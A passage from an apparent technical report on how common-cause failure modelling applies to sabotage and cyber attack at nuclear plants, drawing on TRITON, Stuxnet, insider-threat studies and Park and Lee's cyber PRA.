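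Cost has been the main obstacle to writing several programs, and it is falling. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the technique again because language models can now write many versions of a program cheaply. The post is about software in general and gives no evidence from reactors. Eckhardt and Lee's model gives a reason for caution, because it treats programmers as a random sample from a population, and several programs from one language model may resemble each other more than the work of 27 students did. If every version contains the same misreading of an unusual requirement, θ is close to one for that demand, and ten versions are hardly better than one. Knight and Leveson's method could test whether this happens.

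### One access point for several systems

Diverse programs offer little protection if the same person can replace all of them from the same computer. In *Nuclear power plant instrumentation and control cyber security common vector access*, Turner, McCrory and Dawson of Sandia National Laboratories introduced the term *common vector access* for a specific access point that an attacker can exploit through a single attack sequence. Such an attack may cause related failures in several components, systems or even plants. They recommend finding these "pinch points" and limiting or controlling access to them.

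The idea resembles vital area identification, with access points in place of rooms. Suppose two of four channels run one program and the other two run another. If engineers load both programs from one workstation, the smallest combination of access points that gives an attacker all four channels is that workstation alone. If each pair has its own workstation, the attacker needs both. If both workstations install updates from the same supplier's server, the server alone is enough. Drawings of the channels would not show this, just as those of the fictitious plant's two trains did not show that they met in area 2.

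An access point can link a pump controller, a valve controller and an operator's display that have nothing in common except a network connection, so a common-cause component group does not capture this dependence. The access point is still a coupling factor, and designers can remove it in advance, unlike a plan that attackers share.

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, showed that one malicious program can damage many machines through the controllers they share. It reprogrammed industrial controllers at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz so that they damaged the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. The plant had thousands of centrifuges, but large groups of them took commands from the same controllers, so having many machines gave little protection against altered commands. Redundancy helps in a slow attack when operators get a warning in time to repair or isolate damaged machines, and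 the false readings removed that warning. A later attack is better evidence about redundant safety channels, because the Natanz centrifuges were production equipment.

### TRITON

In August 2017, attackers used malware called TRITON, also known as TRISIS and HatMan, against the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). These controllers stop an industrial process when conditions become dangerous. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attributes the attack to Russian actors with ties to the research institute TsNIIKhM, in *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*. In *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), CISA describes the ability to compromise a safety system directly as nearly unprecedented and beyond what Stuxnet could do.

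The controllers had the kind of redundancy that should be most vulnerable. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that each has three processors that run the same logic and vote on the output in every cycle. If one processor's output differs from that of the other two, the controller takes it out of service. This works well against a random fault in one processor but should be useless against a bad program in all three, because they would all produce the same wrong output.

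The attackers gained remote access to the workstation that engineers use to program the safety controllers, the kind of access point that Turner, McCrory and Dawson describe, and tried to reprogram the controllers. Some controllers then went into a safe state and shut down the process. FireEye, the company that investigated, explained that the application code in the redundant processors had failed a validation check between them (quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure*, 2017). The owner began an investigation, which uncovered the malware. Three identical processors had thus helped to expose an attack, although they give no protection against a design mistake they share.

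Redundancy was only partly responsible for this outcome. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reported FireEye's "moderate confidence" that the attackers had shut the process down by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ICS ATT&CK Changelog* likewise attributes the shutdown to a problem in the malware. If the attackers had changed all three processors consistently, a comparison between them would presumably have found no discrepancy.

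Even so, the redundancy made the attack harder, because the attackers had to keep the copies on three processors consistent while the controller was checking them. With a single processor, there would have been no copy to compare, and the same error might have gone unnoticed. TRITON also shows that a faulty plan may give the attackers away, a possibility missing from the earlier example of a shared plan.

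The safe state mattered at least as much. Dragos points out that a breach of a safety system's security need not make the process unsafe, as long as the system still performs its function or fails safely. It considers an unwanted shutdown the easiest result for an attacker to achieve and the most likely. To cause physical damage, the attackers would need to know which safeguards to remove, what state the process would then reach, and whether any other protection would prevent the damage. Dragos doubts they could learn all this by spying on computer networks. Each installation is also different, so the company judges that the attack would be hard to repeat at other sites, even those with the same controllers.

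Disabling the safety controllers does no damage while the process runs normally. CISA warned that an attack that degraded the process and its safety system at the same time could harm people. It thought someone had very likely developed a companion tool for the process controls, though nobody had found one by the time of its analysis. At a nuclear plant, one attacker could likewise cause both an initiating event and the loss of the systems meant to cope with it.

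The remote attack would have been much less likely to succeed if the physical key switch on the controllers had been set to block program changes. According to Dragos, it had been left in the position that allows them. In the other position, someone would have had to go to the controller and turn the key before changing its logic. At a plant with four controllers in four locked rooms, an attacker would then have to visit each room and could not change every channel from one desk. The key has to be in the blocking position before malware is installed, because CISA found that afterwards a controller carried out the attackers' commands regardless of the key.

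Using different controller models would also have helped. CISA reports that the malware worked only on certain firmware versions, and that newer models with another type of processor would have needed a different version of the malware. A site with both generations would have forced the attackers to do much of their work twice, unless a shared workstation gave them an easier way into both.

A reactor could not always rely on the outcome at the refinery. If the processors that watch for dangerous conditions disagree, the plant can insert the control rods and stop the chain reaction, which is the safe choice. But the cooling pump controllers have to keep the pumps running afterwards. If a failed check made them switch everything off, it would expose the attack but also stop the cooling, as the attacker intended. Designers therefore have to decide separately for each function what the equipment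 should do when its channels disagree, and for cooling there may be no answer that is safe in every situation.

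## Redundant guards and the insider as a common-mode failure

Guards help keep intruders out of pump rooms and away from engineers' workstations, and a plant can hire spare guards much as it installs spare pumps. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US authorities hurried to post more guards at nuclear sites, and experts testifying to Congress recommended even more. Scott Sagan (2004), a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less secure. An added unit may introduce a fault that disables all the others, which Sagan calls a common-mode error. People who know they have backup may work less carefully, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

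### Engines that can destroy the aircraft

Sagan explains common-mode error with jet engines, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop. It can also blow up or start a fire that destroys the other engines and the aircraft. For the illustration, Sagan assumed that 40 percent of engine failures are destructive in this way.

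Let q be the probability that an engine fails during a flight, and c the fraction of failures that are destructive. If any one engine can keep the aircraft in the air, an aircraft with n engines is lost with probability

1 − (1 − cq)^n + [(1 − c)q]^n

The last term is the chance that every engine fails quietly, and the rest is the chance that at least one fails destructively. With c = 0.4 and an invented q of 0.01, far too high for a real engine, the results are:

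| Engines | All fail quietly | At least one fails destructively | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.0040 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| 3 | 0.0000002 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| 4 | 0.000000001 | 0.0159 | 0.0159 |

A second engine makes the aircraft slightly safer, but a third makes it more dangerous than it would be with only one. Even if only 1 percent of failures were destructive, a third engine would bring no benefit at this value of q. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

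The shared term here is roughly ncq, which grows with every engine, so an extra engine can do harm. In the beta-factor model, the shared term is βQt, which stays the same however many trains there are.

Something close to this happened in 1989, when the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines still had ample thrust, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems and the crew lost normal control. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, calls the loss of the DC-10's redundant hydraulic lines a classic example of the common-mode problem.

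Nuclear analysts would classify a spreading engine fire as a cascading failure, not a CCF. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) similarly distinguishes induced failures from those with a common external cause, and argues that Sagan overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. A treacherous guard resembles the engine fire because that guard's actions cause the other guards to fail. A β estimated from guards who were ill or badly trained would not account for failures caused this way.

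### Counting insiders

Suppose each guard has the same small probability p of being an insider, meaning someone who uses authorized access to help an attack. If guards turn independently, a force of n includes at least one insider with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each guard independently has a probability p of 0.001 of being an insider, an invented figure, the chance of at least one insider is 0.5 percent for five guards, 1 percent for ten, 2 percent for 20 and 9.5 percent for 100. Doubling a fairly small force almost doubles the chance.

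Bunn accepts that a larger force is more likely to contain an insider but doubts that one is enough to defeat it. If one of five guards facing three attackers changes sides, the guards are probably in serious trouble, but one turncoat among 20 guards should make little difference. Suppose a force of five loses whenever it contains an insider, and a force of 20 loses only when it contains at least two. If each guard independently has a probability of 0.001 of being an insider, the smaller force loses with probability 0.005 and the larger with probability 0.00019, so the smaller force is about 27 times more likely to lose.

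However, insiders may recruit each other. If one in ten had an accomplice in the guard force, the probability for the 20 guards would be 0.0022, more than ten times higher than without accomplices. That would still be less than half the figure for five guards, but the larger force would be riskier if more than about a quarter of insiders had accomplices. The fraction of insiders with accomplices plays the same role here as β does for pumps.

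### Two-person rules

Bunn's comparison concerns a gunfight. The engine formula is a better guide when a guard quietly lets someone through a door, because that guard doesn't need to outnumber anybody. Bunn's answer is a *two-person rule*, which requires at least two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Such a rule is routine for people who handle nuclear weapons, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version. A very small force may not have enough people to follow the rule, so hiring more guards can also reduce the danger from insiders.

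The two-person rule makes two people into a redundant pair. If each guard has a probability p = 0.001 of being an insider, and guards turn independently, both members of a randomly chosen pair would be insiders about once in a million pairs. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a case in which independence failed. The vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland could be opened only by two managers together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced both to help and escaped with £26 million. A background check on either manager would have been little help, because coercion can work on loyal employees.

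In 1984 security officials posted extra guards at the home of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, after she received death threats during a conflict with Sikh separatists. Two of her guards, one who had served her for years and one newly added, then killed her. Sagan said in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel at Stanford, that the two were cousins and had conspired to be put on duty together. A two-person rule does not protect against two people who arrange to work together, though assigning partners at random would make such a plan harder. The case only partly supports Sagan's warning about adding guards, since one of the assassins would have been there anyway.

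### Whether guards are spare units

In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) replied that redundancy as Sagan discusses it has little relevance to nuclear security. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary in *How a System Backfires*, part of the objection is that a single guard may not be able to perform the required function. If a site needs eight guards to hold off an assault, only guards beyond the eighth are redundant.

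This is a good reason not to multiply the failure probabilities of individual guards as if the guards were pumps. The insider problem remains, though, because the ninth guard may be an insider whether or not analysts call that guard redundant.

Apostolakis recommended a risk-informed approach to terrorism, which in nuclear regulation generally means combining risk estimates with engineering judgment and fixed safety rules. An owner could then compare an extra guard with a stronger door or a relocated pump by how much each reduces the danger. Estimating overall risk would also require an attack frequency, which the design basis threat does not supply.

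### Shirking depends on the formula

Sagan's second mechanism is that guards, unlike redundant pumps, know about one another and may leave the work to others. To illustrate this, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards.

Bunn changed the assumption so that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. In another version, a lone guard is only 10 percent effective, but effectiveness grows by a fifth with each addition up to ten guards. The table shows the effectiveness of the whole force, if an attack succeeds only when every guard fails independently:

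| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Grows at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The best size for the force is two guards in the first column, about five in the second, and ten or more in the last two. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, which suggests that experienced managers don't expect effectiveness to collapse. That is weak evidence, since Sagan was questioning exactly this kind of belief. Effectiveness also falls eventually in the 0.85 version, where a force of 30 guards would be only 18 percent effective, much worse than a single guard.

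In all of these formulas, the guards' failures are independent. Shirking raises each guard's failure probability, as if installing another pump increased Qt for every pump.

Bunn gives practical reasons why adding guards could raise or lower their effectiveness. Guards at some US plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, so reinforcements might persuade them to stay and fight. But a plant that expands its guard force quickly may overwork its guards, rush background checks or hold down pay, and interviews suggested that all three had happened at some plants after 2001.

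Shirking occurs in security work. Two FBI-led task forces knew about an army psychiatrist's messages to a radical cleric before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Each thought the other was following the correspondence, and neither was. An analyst can't tell from one such case whether the tenth guard reduces everyone's effort by 15 percent, 5 percent or not at all.

### Confidence in the backup

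Sagan's main example of overcompensation is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986. Each critical joint in its booster rockets had two rubber O-rings, the second meant to seal the joint if the first leaked. Four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, initially supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had stiffened both rings, and both failed.

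The cold weather stiffened both rings, which was an ordinary common-cause failure. Sagan argues that confidence in the second ring encouraged people to launch in conditions that made it fail too. Other accounts of the decision put more weight on pressure to launch, or on rules that required engineers to prove a danger before managers would act on it. These explanations are compatible with Sagan's, so it is hard to tell how far reliance on the second ring influenced the decision.

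*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) distinguishes the logic engineers use to design a system from the logic people use to operate it. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Carroll regards the feeling of safety as redundancy's most important effect. Engineers included the second O-ring to protect against a leak in the first, but before the launch managers treated it as a reason to accept doubts about the first. A fault tree drawn from the design would show both seals but not the second seal's effect on the managers.

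### A simulated guard force

In the 2007 conference paper, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a simulation of a generic security system. The simulation starts with eight guards at two facilities that need ten. Managers hire in proportion to the perceived shortfall in security, which lags behind the real shortfall. Their budget covers about 60 guards. If nothing else changes, hiring raises security to its target.

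Ghaffarzadegan then assumed that managers could properly control only ten guards, and that infiltration became easier as the force outgrew this capacity. One infiltrator would add ten times the attackers' original strength. Setting aside the time delays, the published equations give these results:

| Guards | Share who are infiltrators | Guards needed to match the attackers | Security (target 1) |
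|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 10.5 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 0.1% | 11.1 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 1% | 22 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 40 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 1.5% | 100 | 0.60 |

Security almost reaches its target with 11 guards but collapses with the twelfth, because the model assumes that the share of infiltrators then rises tenfold. The managers respond by hiring more guards, and security never recovers. If the share of infiltrators stayed constant, at any level, the same equations would show security rising with every new guard. The backfire in this model therefore comes from the loss of control over the guards, not simply from having more potential insiders, which was Sagan's basic point.

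Shirking alone made the guard force inefficient, but security still reached its target. Combined with infiltration, shirking made the collapse worse, because managers hired even more guards to compensate for the lost effort. Overcompensation, in which managers opened new facilities when they felt secure, did not cause a collapse by itself, but over a longer period it left the system vulnerable to infiltration, no matter how weak the attackers were at the start. In the journal version, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) concluded that the results supported two of the three hypotheses, common-mode error and shirking.

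"Supported" here means that the mechanisms can produce the predicted behavior under the chosen assumptions, one of which is the tenfold jump. Ghaffarzadegan used simulation partly because real security data are hard to obtain. The more useful result is that security reached its target when managers' ability to control the guards grew along with the force. This suggests that a real plant should expand its guard force no faster than it can screen and supervise recruits.

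### Evidence on insiders

Bunn points out that Sagan never recommended against hiring more guards. The two agree that an added guard can weaken a force as well as strengthen it, so it is wrong to treat guards as independent backups. Which effect is larger depends on p, how many insiders it takes to defeat the force, and how often insiders work together. Sagan said at the 2017 panel that the exchange had made both of them realize how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

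*Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990) examined 62 reported incidents outside the nuclear industry for the US Department of Energy's nuclear programs. Bunn and Sagan cite it for the finding that guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. An analyst cannot estimate p from that percentage without also knowing how many guards at comparable sites stole nothing. Incident reports on pumps have the same limitation, because they do not count the pumps that worked.

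Estimates of how often insiders conspire vary widely. The same work puts conspiracies at about 10 percent of the crimes examined, or roughly six if that refers to all 62. On the Stanford panel, Bunn described a Sandia study of major thefts from heavily guarded sites, in which thefts by several insiders were more common than thefts by one. The two results need not conflict, because large thefts may require more people. But the choice of estimate affects the earlier comparison, where the force of 20 guards does better if the rate is 10 percent and the force of five would do better if it were above one-half.

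Nuclear records are thinner. Bunn and Sagan cite an NRC count of 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, most of them attributed to insiders. They also describe apparent insider sabotage of a diesel generator at the San Onofre plant in California in 2012, while the plant was shut down. They mention damage to only one generator, so the incident is poor evidence that an insider will defeat every train. Secrecy probably hides other cases.

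Bunn suggests using mock attacks to measure how a guard force's performance changes with its size. But guards usually know when an exercise is happening, so they are unlikely to shirk during it. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant, managers at the security contractor told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the mock attackers would target. The contractor was rated "outstanding" and collected bonuses. Even an honest exercise would leave p unknown, because it measures how well guards fight, not how many would help a real attacker.

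## Which parts of common-cause modelling carry over to sabotage

An analyst studying sabotage can use some parts of common-cause methods without accepting the rest. One part describes which equipment each safety function needs, what the trains share, and what happens if they stop. This description is about as useful for analysing an attack as for analysing a steam leak. The rest consists of numbers that analysts estimate from past failures, and most of these are less useful for analysing an attack.

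### Fault trees and consequence calculations

The logic of the fault tree carries over to sabotage. If pumps A and B are both out of action, the reactor gets no water from them, whether their bearings seized or somebody cut their cables. As in vital area analysis, the analyst has to add events that the PRA left out as too unlikely to happen by accident.

The physics of accidents also carries over to sabotage. The Los Alamos engineers who reviewed plant security used TRAC, a program that simulates the flow of heat and water through a reactor. They observed that the code treats a component lost to sabotage the same as one lost to an accident. One of their sabotage scenarios began with a loss of all AC power and an open relief valve on the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure of the cooling water. They then kept the high-pressure injection pumps off for various lengths of time.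 In the simulation, a steam bubble formed in the core, grew, and uncovered the core's midpoint within 23 minutes. Many key events of the Three Mile Island accident, which was not deliberate, matched this scenario.

Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, use a PRA in a similar way to estimate how close real incidents came to core damage. They set the failure probability of whatever failed to one and leave the remaining equipment at its ordinary failure probability. If an earthquake breaks a small pipe and disables the emergency generators, they enter a small leak and failed generators, so the model does not need to include the earthquake. In one of their examples, a boiling-water reactor loses grid power and one of its two emergency generators fails, which gives a core damage probability of 0.0013.

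An analyst could enter an attacker's damage in the same way. However, the ordinary failure probability for the remaining equipment is right only if the attacker has finished or the guards have stopped the attack. It is far too low if the attacker is on the way to the second generator.

### Coupling factors and defences

An attacker can use every coupling factor on the analyst's checklist. One explosion can disable pumps that share a room, one exploit can compromise channels that share a program, and one dishonest technician can sabotage trains that share a maintenance crew. The checklist also needs items such as keys, passwords and programming workstations, which matter less in accidents.

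*Cyber Risk Considerations for Nuclear Digital I&C Systems* (Eggers, 2024) is a good starting point for digital equipment. It lists five pathways for an attack: wired networks, wireless networks, portable media, direct physical access and the supply chain. US plants typically use one-way data links to separate their control systems from business networks. Eggers considers this arguably the most effective measure they have taken, but it closes only the wired pathway. Eggers also counts design documents and stored passwords as part of a digital system. By that reasoning, two channels with different hardware and software are still coupled if their passwords are in the same file.

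The guidance for the US failure database, which Wishart and colleagues summarize, makes a distinction that also applies to sabotage. A *conditioning event* makes a component more likely to fail, and a *trigger event* then activates the failure. When steam ruined the electronics in a badly sealed pump cabinet, the bad seal was the conditioning event and the steam leak was the trigger. At the Saudi refinery, the key switch left in the programming position was a conditioning event, and the attackers supplied the trigger. A plant can find and correct such conditions without predicting who or what will trigger a failure.

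Analysts also draw up cause-defence matrices, with a cause in each row, a defence in each column, and a rating of how well the one works against the other. The ratings in this example are invented:

| Cause | Separate rooms | Different designs | Separate crews, each admitted to one train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam leak in one room | Strong | Weak | None |
| Faulty maintenance procedure | None | Moderate | Strong |
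| Explosion in one room | Strong | None | None |
| Dishonest technician | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Several attackers acting together | Weak | Weak | Weak |

The matrix works for accidents and attacks, but the analyst has to read it differently for each. For accidents, the analyst weights each row by how often the cause occurs, so a defence against frequent steam leaks is valuable even if it does nothing about rarer causes. An attacker can choose the row, and with enough people would choose the last one here. A fourth measure for steam leaks would not help against that attack, so the plant needs something missing from the table, such as guards or an alarm.

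Adding a second supplier makes it harder to compromise both trains, but it also gives attackers more places from which to compromise one. Eggers notes that more than a dozen companies may be involved in making even a simple digital transmitter.

The numerical scores on checklists such as Humphreys' do not carry over, because engineers calibrated them to ordinary failures.

### Four assumptions behind the numbers

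Beta and alpha factors summarize past failures, so analysts who apply them to the future have to assume that new failures will resemble old ones. This is reasonable for pumps, because bearings wear out in much the same way over the decades. The US database has no code for deliberate damage, so its factors almost entirely leave out attacks. Adding a record of attacks would not solve the problem because, as Eggers points out, threats and vulnerabilities keep changing. Attackers may soon be able to exploit a newly discovered software flaw at every plant with the same controller.

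The models also assume that the components in a group are interchangeable. Suppose a plant has three pumps, A, B and C, and needs two of them. An attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling A and B, which share a room, but only a 10 percent chance for either of the other pairs. The average for a pair is 37 percent, which is the right figure for a cause that strikes pairs at random. But an attacker who knows the layout will choose A and B, with a 90 percent chance of success.

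Common-cause modelling also assumes that causes do not respond to defences. Repainting pump A, for example, does not make corrosion more likely in pump B. Analysts rely on this assumption when they count an event from another plant as half an event because their own plant inspects its filters more often. Attackers, however, can switch to another route when one is closed. Suppose they have three possible routes, with success rates of 60, 50 and 40 percent, and the owner closes the best one. If attackers picked routes at random without knowing about the closure, their average success rate would fall from 50 to 30 percent, a reduction of two fifths. If they always took the best open route, it would fall from 60 to 50 percent, a reduction of only one sixth.

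Finally, analysts assume that shared failures stay within one common-cause component group, so they usually treat components of different design as independent. This assumption is already doubtful for accidents. Ayoub and colleagues say most PRAs leave out causes that affect several systems at once, such as a poor safety culture or flawed procedures. They include these causes and put the β between systems at 0.02 to 2 percent, citing international data that gave slightly less than 2 percent. If two systems each fail with probability 0.0001 and are independent, both fail with probability 0.00000001. With a β of 2 percent, the probability that both fail is 0.000002, which is 200 times higher.

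A β of 2 percent means that about 49 in 50 failures of the first system leave the second unaffected by the same cause. β is low because ordinary causes seldom happen to affect both systems. But an attacker who has disabled the first system goes on to attack the second because it is the backup. If that attack had an even chance of success, β should be 50 percent, 25 times the published value. A different design may make the second system harder to attack, but being in a different component group does not.

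### Malice as a cause category

The causal alpha-factor model estimates separate alphas for five groups of causes, so analysts could add malice as a sixth, but they would have almost no data for it. With no recorded attacks, an analyst using the generic prior for pairs would conclude that only 2 percent of successful sabotage acts disable both pumps. A single recorded act against one component, like the damage to one generator at San Onofre, would lower the estimate slightly. Five recorded attacks that each wrecked both pumps would raise it only to about 20 percent. The prior is based on failures from dirt, wear and maintenance errors, and it has the weight of about 23 events, so it would outweigh any plausible number of recorded attacks.

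The way failures are coded could also hide sabotage. Wishart and colleagues note that the database usually records the proximate cause, the condition that most visibly led to the failure. A coder might record a valve closed by a saboteur as an accidental human action, and blast damage as an environmental load. Wishart and colleagues suggest that coders assign weights to several causes, such as half to wear and half to the maintenance that missed it. An entry could then show that a saboteur exploited a poor procedure, but the weights would not add any cases to the database.

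Ayoub and colleagues also point out that the causal model is for assessing incidents and has no direct use in a plant's standard PRA, which does not break component failures down by cause. When a failure could have spread to the other trains, they set Qt to one, so the probability that a shared cause has disabled the whole group becomes β, for which they use 2 to 20 percent. That estimate would be dangerously low if a crew found that someone had cut a cable to pump A. The operators should assume that pump B is damaged too until somebody has inspected it, which takes hours at most and makes the estimate unnecessary.

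For forecasting, the reviewers' argument about debris in water intakes applies even more strongly to sabotage, because one attack can both cause the initiating event and disable the pumps. Analysts should therefore model the attack as a separate cause with its own consequences.

### Bounding an attack

To represent a successful attack, the analyst has to set the probability of the shared event to one, which means setting both β and Qt, each pump's failure probability, to one. Setting only β to one leaves Qt at its ordinary value.

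An analyst can get a useful bound by assuming that the attacker succeeds completely within stated limits, such as one room, one workstation or one type of software, and that the rest of the plant works normally. If the analyst assumes instead that the attacker disables everything, core damage is certain at every plant, and the calculation cannot help anyone choose between designs.

### Park and Lee's cyber PRA

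*Probabilistic safety assessment-based importance analysis of cyber-attacks on nuclear power plants* (Park and Lee, 2018) applies this kind of analysis to the OPR-1000, a South Korean pressurized-water reactor. Because nobody can reliably estimate how often deliberate attacks will occur, the paper takes each attack as given and calculates its consequences.

They started from an existing PRA and added events for four types of attack:

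- attacks on digital safety systems themselves
- attacks on the controllers of pumps, valves and other analog equipment
- attacks on displays, so that operators fail to act or do the wrong thing
- attacks that start an accident, such as a leak of cooling water

PRA software normally discards very unlikely combinations of failures to save computing time. Park and Lee lowered the cut-off from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵ when they screened for important components, because a combination that is very unlikely to happen by accident may be easy to produce on purpose. They assumed that any digital equipment under attack fails completely. They also assumed that the four redundant trains of each main safety system run identical software, so that one attack can disable the modules in all four.

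Two of those systems matter most. The reactor protection system shuts the reactor down, and the safeguards actuation system starts emergency equipment such as the injection pumps. The first results are for attacks that disable equipment without starting an accident:

| What the attack disables | Core damage frequency multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown signals | 40.9 |
| Automatic shutdown signals and the operators' manual backup | 125 |
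| Automatic safeguards signals | 5.32 |
| Automatic safeguards signals and manual start of high-pressure injection | 1,502 |

The last figure is so high because the PRA relies heavily on operators to start the injection pumps by hand. If the loss of the manual backup is the only difference between the paired scenarios, the ratios imply that operators in the model have about a one in three chance of failing to shut the reactor down manually, but only about a one in 350 chance of failing to start the safeguards. In an ordinary PRA, a highly reliable operator is a reason to worry less about the automatic system, but an attacker gains most by removing the backup that the analyst trusted most.

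These figures are multiples of a yearly rate, so the danger depends on how long the damage stays hidden. For example, Ayoub and colleagues calculated a mean core damage frequency of 0.000039 per year for a generic Westinghouse reactor. Multiplied by 1,502, it becomes 0.059 per year. If operators discovered the attack after half a month, the probability of core damage in that time would be about 0.0024.

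An attacker who also starts an accident does not have to wait. Park and Lee's other results assume that the attack has caused a small leak of cooling water:

| What else the attack does | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Disables automatic shutdown signals | 1.23% |
| Disables automatic shutdown signals and manual backup | 1.41% |
| Disables automatic safeguards signals | Less than 1% |
| Prevents operators from starting safeguards manually | Less than 1% |
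| Misleads operators into switching off the injection pumps | 16.5% |

The worst case resembles the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island. In it, every pump and safeguards channel is in working order, so common-cause factors for that equipment do not affect the result. Park and Lee give no result for a leak combined with the loss of both automatic and manual safeguards, a combination that would presumably be at least as dangerous.

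The figures of 1.23 and 1.41 percent are low partly because the attacker in these scenarios does not attack the *diverse protection system*, a backup shutdown system separate from the main one. The calculation keeps this backup at its ordinary reliability. The results therefore bound an attack on the main system alone, but they would be too low for an attacker who could reach both.

Park and Lee also compared the loss of one module with the loss of all modules of the same type. The table shows the rise in core damage frequency:

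| Modules | One fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| Processors that compare measurements with shutdown limits | No effect | 1,243% |
| Safeguards input modules | No effect | 416% |
| Safeguards logic modules | 19% | 557% |
| Diverse protection system processors | 132% | 132% |

The main shutdown system has four channels, any two of which can trigger a shutdown, so losing one hardly matters. The diverse system has only two channels, and both are needed to trigger a shutdown. This prevents needless shutdowns, but it also lets an attacker disable the system by disabling one channel. The fault tree shows this weakness without any information about attackers, but an owner who only counted channels would miss it.

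The risk model's ranking of devices is more useful than the individual numbers. Eggers reports that the average US power reactor has about 2,000 *critical digital assets*, digital devices the owner must protect because they serve safety, security or emergency functions. Park and Lee (2018), in *Application of Probabilistic Risk Assessment to Cyber Security*, cite research that put 70 to 80 percent of a plant's digital assets in this category. They propose ranking these assets by how much core damage frequency would rise if each failed, so that the owner could start with the shutdown system's output modules and leave the watchdog timers, which monitor other modules for faults, until later. They also warn that a low-ranked device needs a second look if an attack could disable all its copies.

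Such a ranking shows what is worth protecting but not what is easy to attack. If the output modules were almost impossible to reach and a less important controller had an open wireless connection, the owner might do better to protect the controller first. Park and Lee plan to use the difficulty of an attack in place of its frequency. They also assume that equipment under attack always stops working, but some attacks would only degrade it. They included only accidents covered by the existing PRA, although attackers might cause others.

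### What a bound can decide

Park and Lee recommend giving operators analog displays of the most important measurements, so that false data on the digital screens would not mislead them. Suppose an owner can afford either these displays or an ordinary safety improvement that would lower core damage frequency by one in a million per year. (That figure is invented.)

In the worst case above, an attack causes a leak and operators switch off the injection pumps, with a 16.5 percent chance of core damage. Assume that every such attack succeeds and that the displays would remove the whole 16.5 percent. If attacks of this type occur *f* times per reactor-year, the displays lower core damage frequency by 0.165*f*. The two investments are then equally good when

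0.165*f* = 0.000001

which gives an *f* of about 0.000006, or one attack in 165,000 reactor-years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is one in 1,650 years.

Considering this attack alone, an owner who believes that such attacks are rarer than this can choose the ordinary improvement, because both assumptions favored the displays. Believing that they are more frequent isn't yet enough to justify the displays, since real attacks may fail. If only one in ten succeeded, the break-even point would be one attempt in 16,500 reactor-years. The calculation gives people a specific frequency to argue about, though it doesn't estimate how often attacks occur. The displays might also prevent accidents in which a faulty instrument misleads the operators, and the owner would have to add that benefit separately.

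### US rules in 2026

In the United States, different rules cover a programming mistake in all four channels and a malicious change to all four. The safety review deals with the mistake. The Commission's policy on digital CCF goes back to a memorandum of July 1993, and NRC reviewers use the guidance in Branch Technical Position 7-19 to judge whether a design has enough defence in depth and diversity to cope with such failures.

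Cyber attack falls under the NRC's security rules. Section 73.54 of its regulations requires owners to provide high assurance that they have adequately protected the digital systems behind safety, security and emergency functions against cyber attacks, up to and including the design basis threat. The rule tests protection against a defined attacker and does not involve calculating how often an attack would lead to core damage.

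In 2006, the NRC issued a single guide, Revision 2 of Regulatory Guide 1.152, that covered reliability, design quality and "cyber-security" for computers in safety systems. The NRC later described the guide as covering "a secure development and operational environment" instead of "cyber-security". The guide's fourth revision is *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023). Guidance on cyber security programs is now in Regulatory Guide 5.71.

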